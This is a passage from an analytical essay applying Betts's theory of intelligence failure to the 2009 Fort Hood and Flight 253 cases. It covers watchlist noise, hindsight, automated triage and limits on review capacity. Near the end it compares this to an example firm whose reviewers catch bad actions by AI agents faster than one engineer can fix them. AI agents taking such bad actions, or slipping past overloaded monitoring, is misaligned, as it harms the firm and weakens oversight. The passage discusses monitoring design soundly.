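The reaction to the attack illustrates Betts's argument. Nominations to the watchlists of suspected terrorists rose so sharply, and warnings became so common, that the review panel feared the agencies would create a new problem of separating signals from noise. American airport officers were screening 1.8 million travellers a day, so a rule that wrongly stopped one in 10,000 would have stopped 180 innocent people daily.

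### Unwilling leaders and hindsight

Betts thought the most serious mistakes usually lay with the leaders who received intelligence, rather than with those who collected it. Stalin, for example, dismissed many warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. This explanation fits the two cases from 2009 poorly, because no senior official received a specific warning about Hasan or Abdulmutallab and rejected it. A milder version fits Flight 253, because the White House found that intelligence leaders hadn't assigned more analysts to the full threat from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, despite earlier reports that the branch could endanger the United States.

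Hindsight affects all three cases. An investigator who knows the attacker's name can collect and compare every report about him in a day, which nobody could do beforehand. The Senate committee acknowledges this and notes that officials described the reports as a few among thousands, at a time when other threats seemed more pressing.

To correct for hindsight, an inquiry would have to count how many other people looked equally suspicious at the time. Suppose 200 people had a worried relative and a possible link to Yemen, and investigating each took two working days. Checking them all would have taken 400 working days, so missing one would be understandable, but it would be hard to excuse if there were only five.

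### What automated triage changes

Automated triage means using software to sort incoming material and decide what a person should see first. In 2010, the review panel asked for alerts that would compare each new report with older ones as it arrived. The panel thought these alerts could have linked the messages between Hasan and Aulaqi. It also asked for searches that tolerate misspellings and for a single search across many databases.

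The Webster Commission describes why searching for exact words wasn't enough. In a 1985 study, lawyers and other professionals searched 40,000 documents for material about a train accident. They believed they had found more than 75% of it but had found only about 20%, because many documents used words such as "incident" or "situation" instead of "accident". Language models can now recognise many such equivalents. The commission did not consider computers an adequate substitute for translators, but language models can now draft a translation within seconds, so a message like those of September 10 no longer has to wait two days for a first reading.

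These abilities shorten the queues for translation and search. Agencies keep much of their work secret, though, so outsiders can't easily tell how many threats the software misses. People still have to decide what would make a message worrying and whether an innocent explanation is good enough. If software had shown the investigator in Washington all of Hasan's messages together, he would have had much better evidence, and his supervisor later said the office would have opened a preliminary investigation. But someone would still have had to decide whether to interview an army officer whose file praised him.

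### Adding records without adding capacity

After Nidal Hasan's 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, the FBI began requiring its offices to act on every lead they received, except those sent only for information. The Webster Commission welcomed the change but thought it would have made no difference in Hasan's case, because the Washington field office would have carried out the same quick check. Requiring a later stage of review to accept more work doesn't give its staff the time or knowledge to do it well.

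The example firm could have the same problem. With a good risk score, its reviewers find 18 bad actions a day. If the one engineer who corrects the agents can trace the causes of five a day, the backlog grows by 13 a day and reaches 260 after 20 working days. More detailed logs or extra reviewers would add to the backlog unless they helped the engineer work faster, for example by grouping cases with the same cause.

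Extra records are still useful if people can connect them later. The San Diego agent first marked Hasan's second message as unimportant, then included it in the lead after finding it again alongside the first. The example firm would likewise need software that connects the changed bank details with the payment that followed, and someone with the time and authority to stop the payment.
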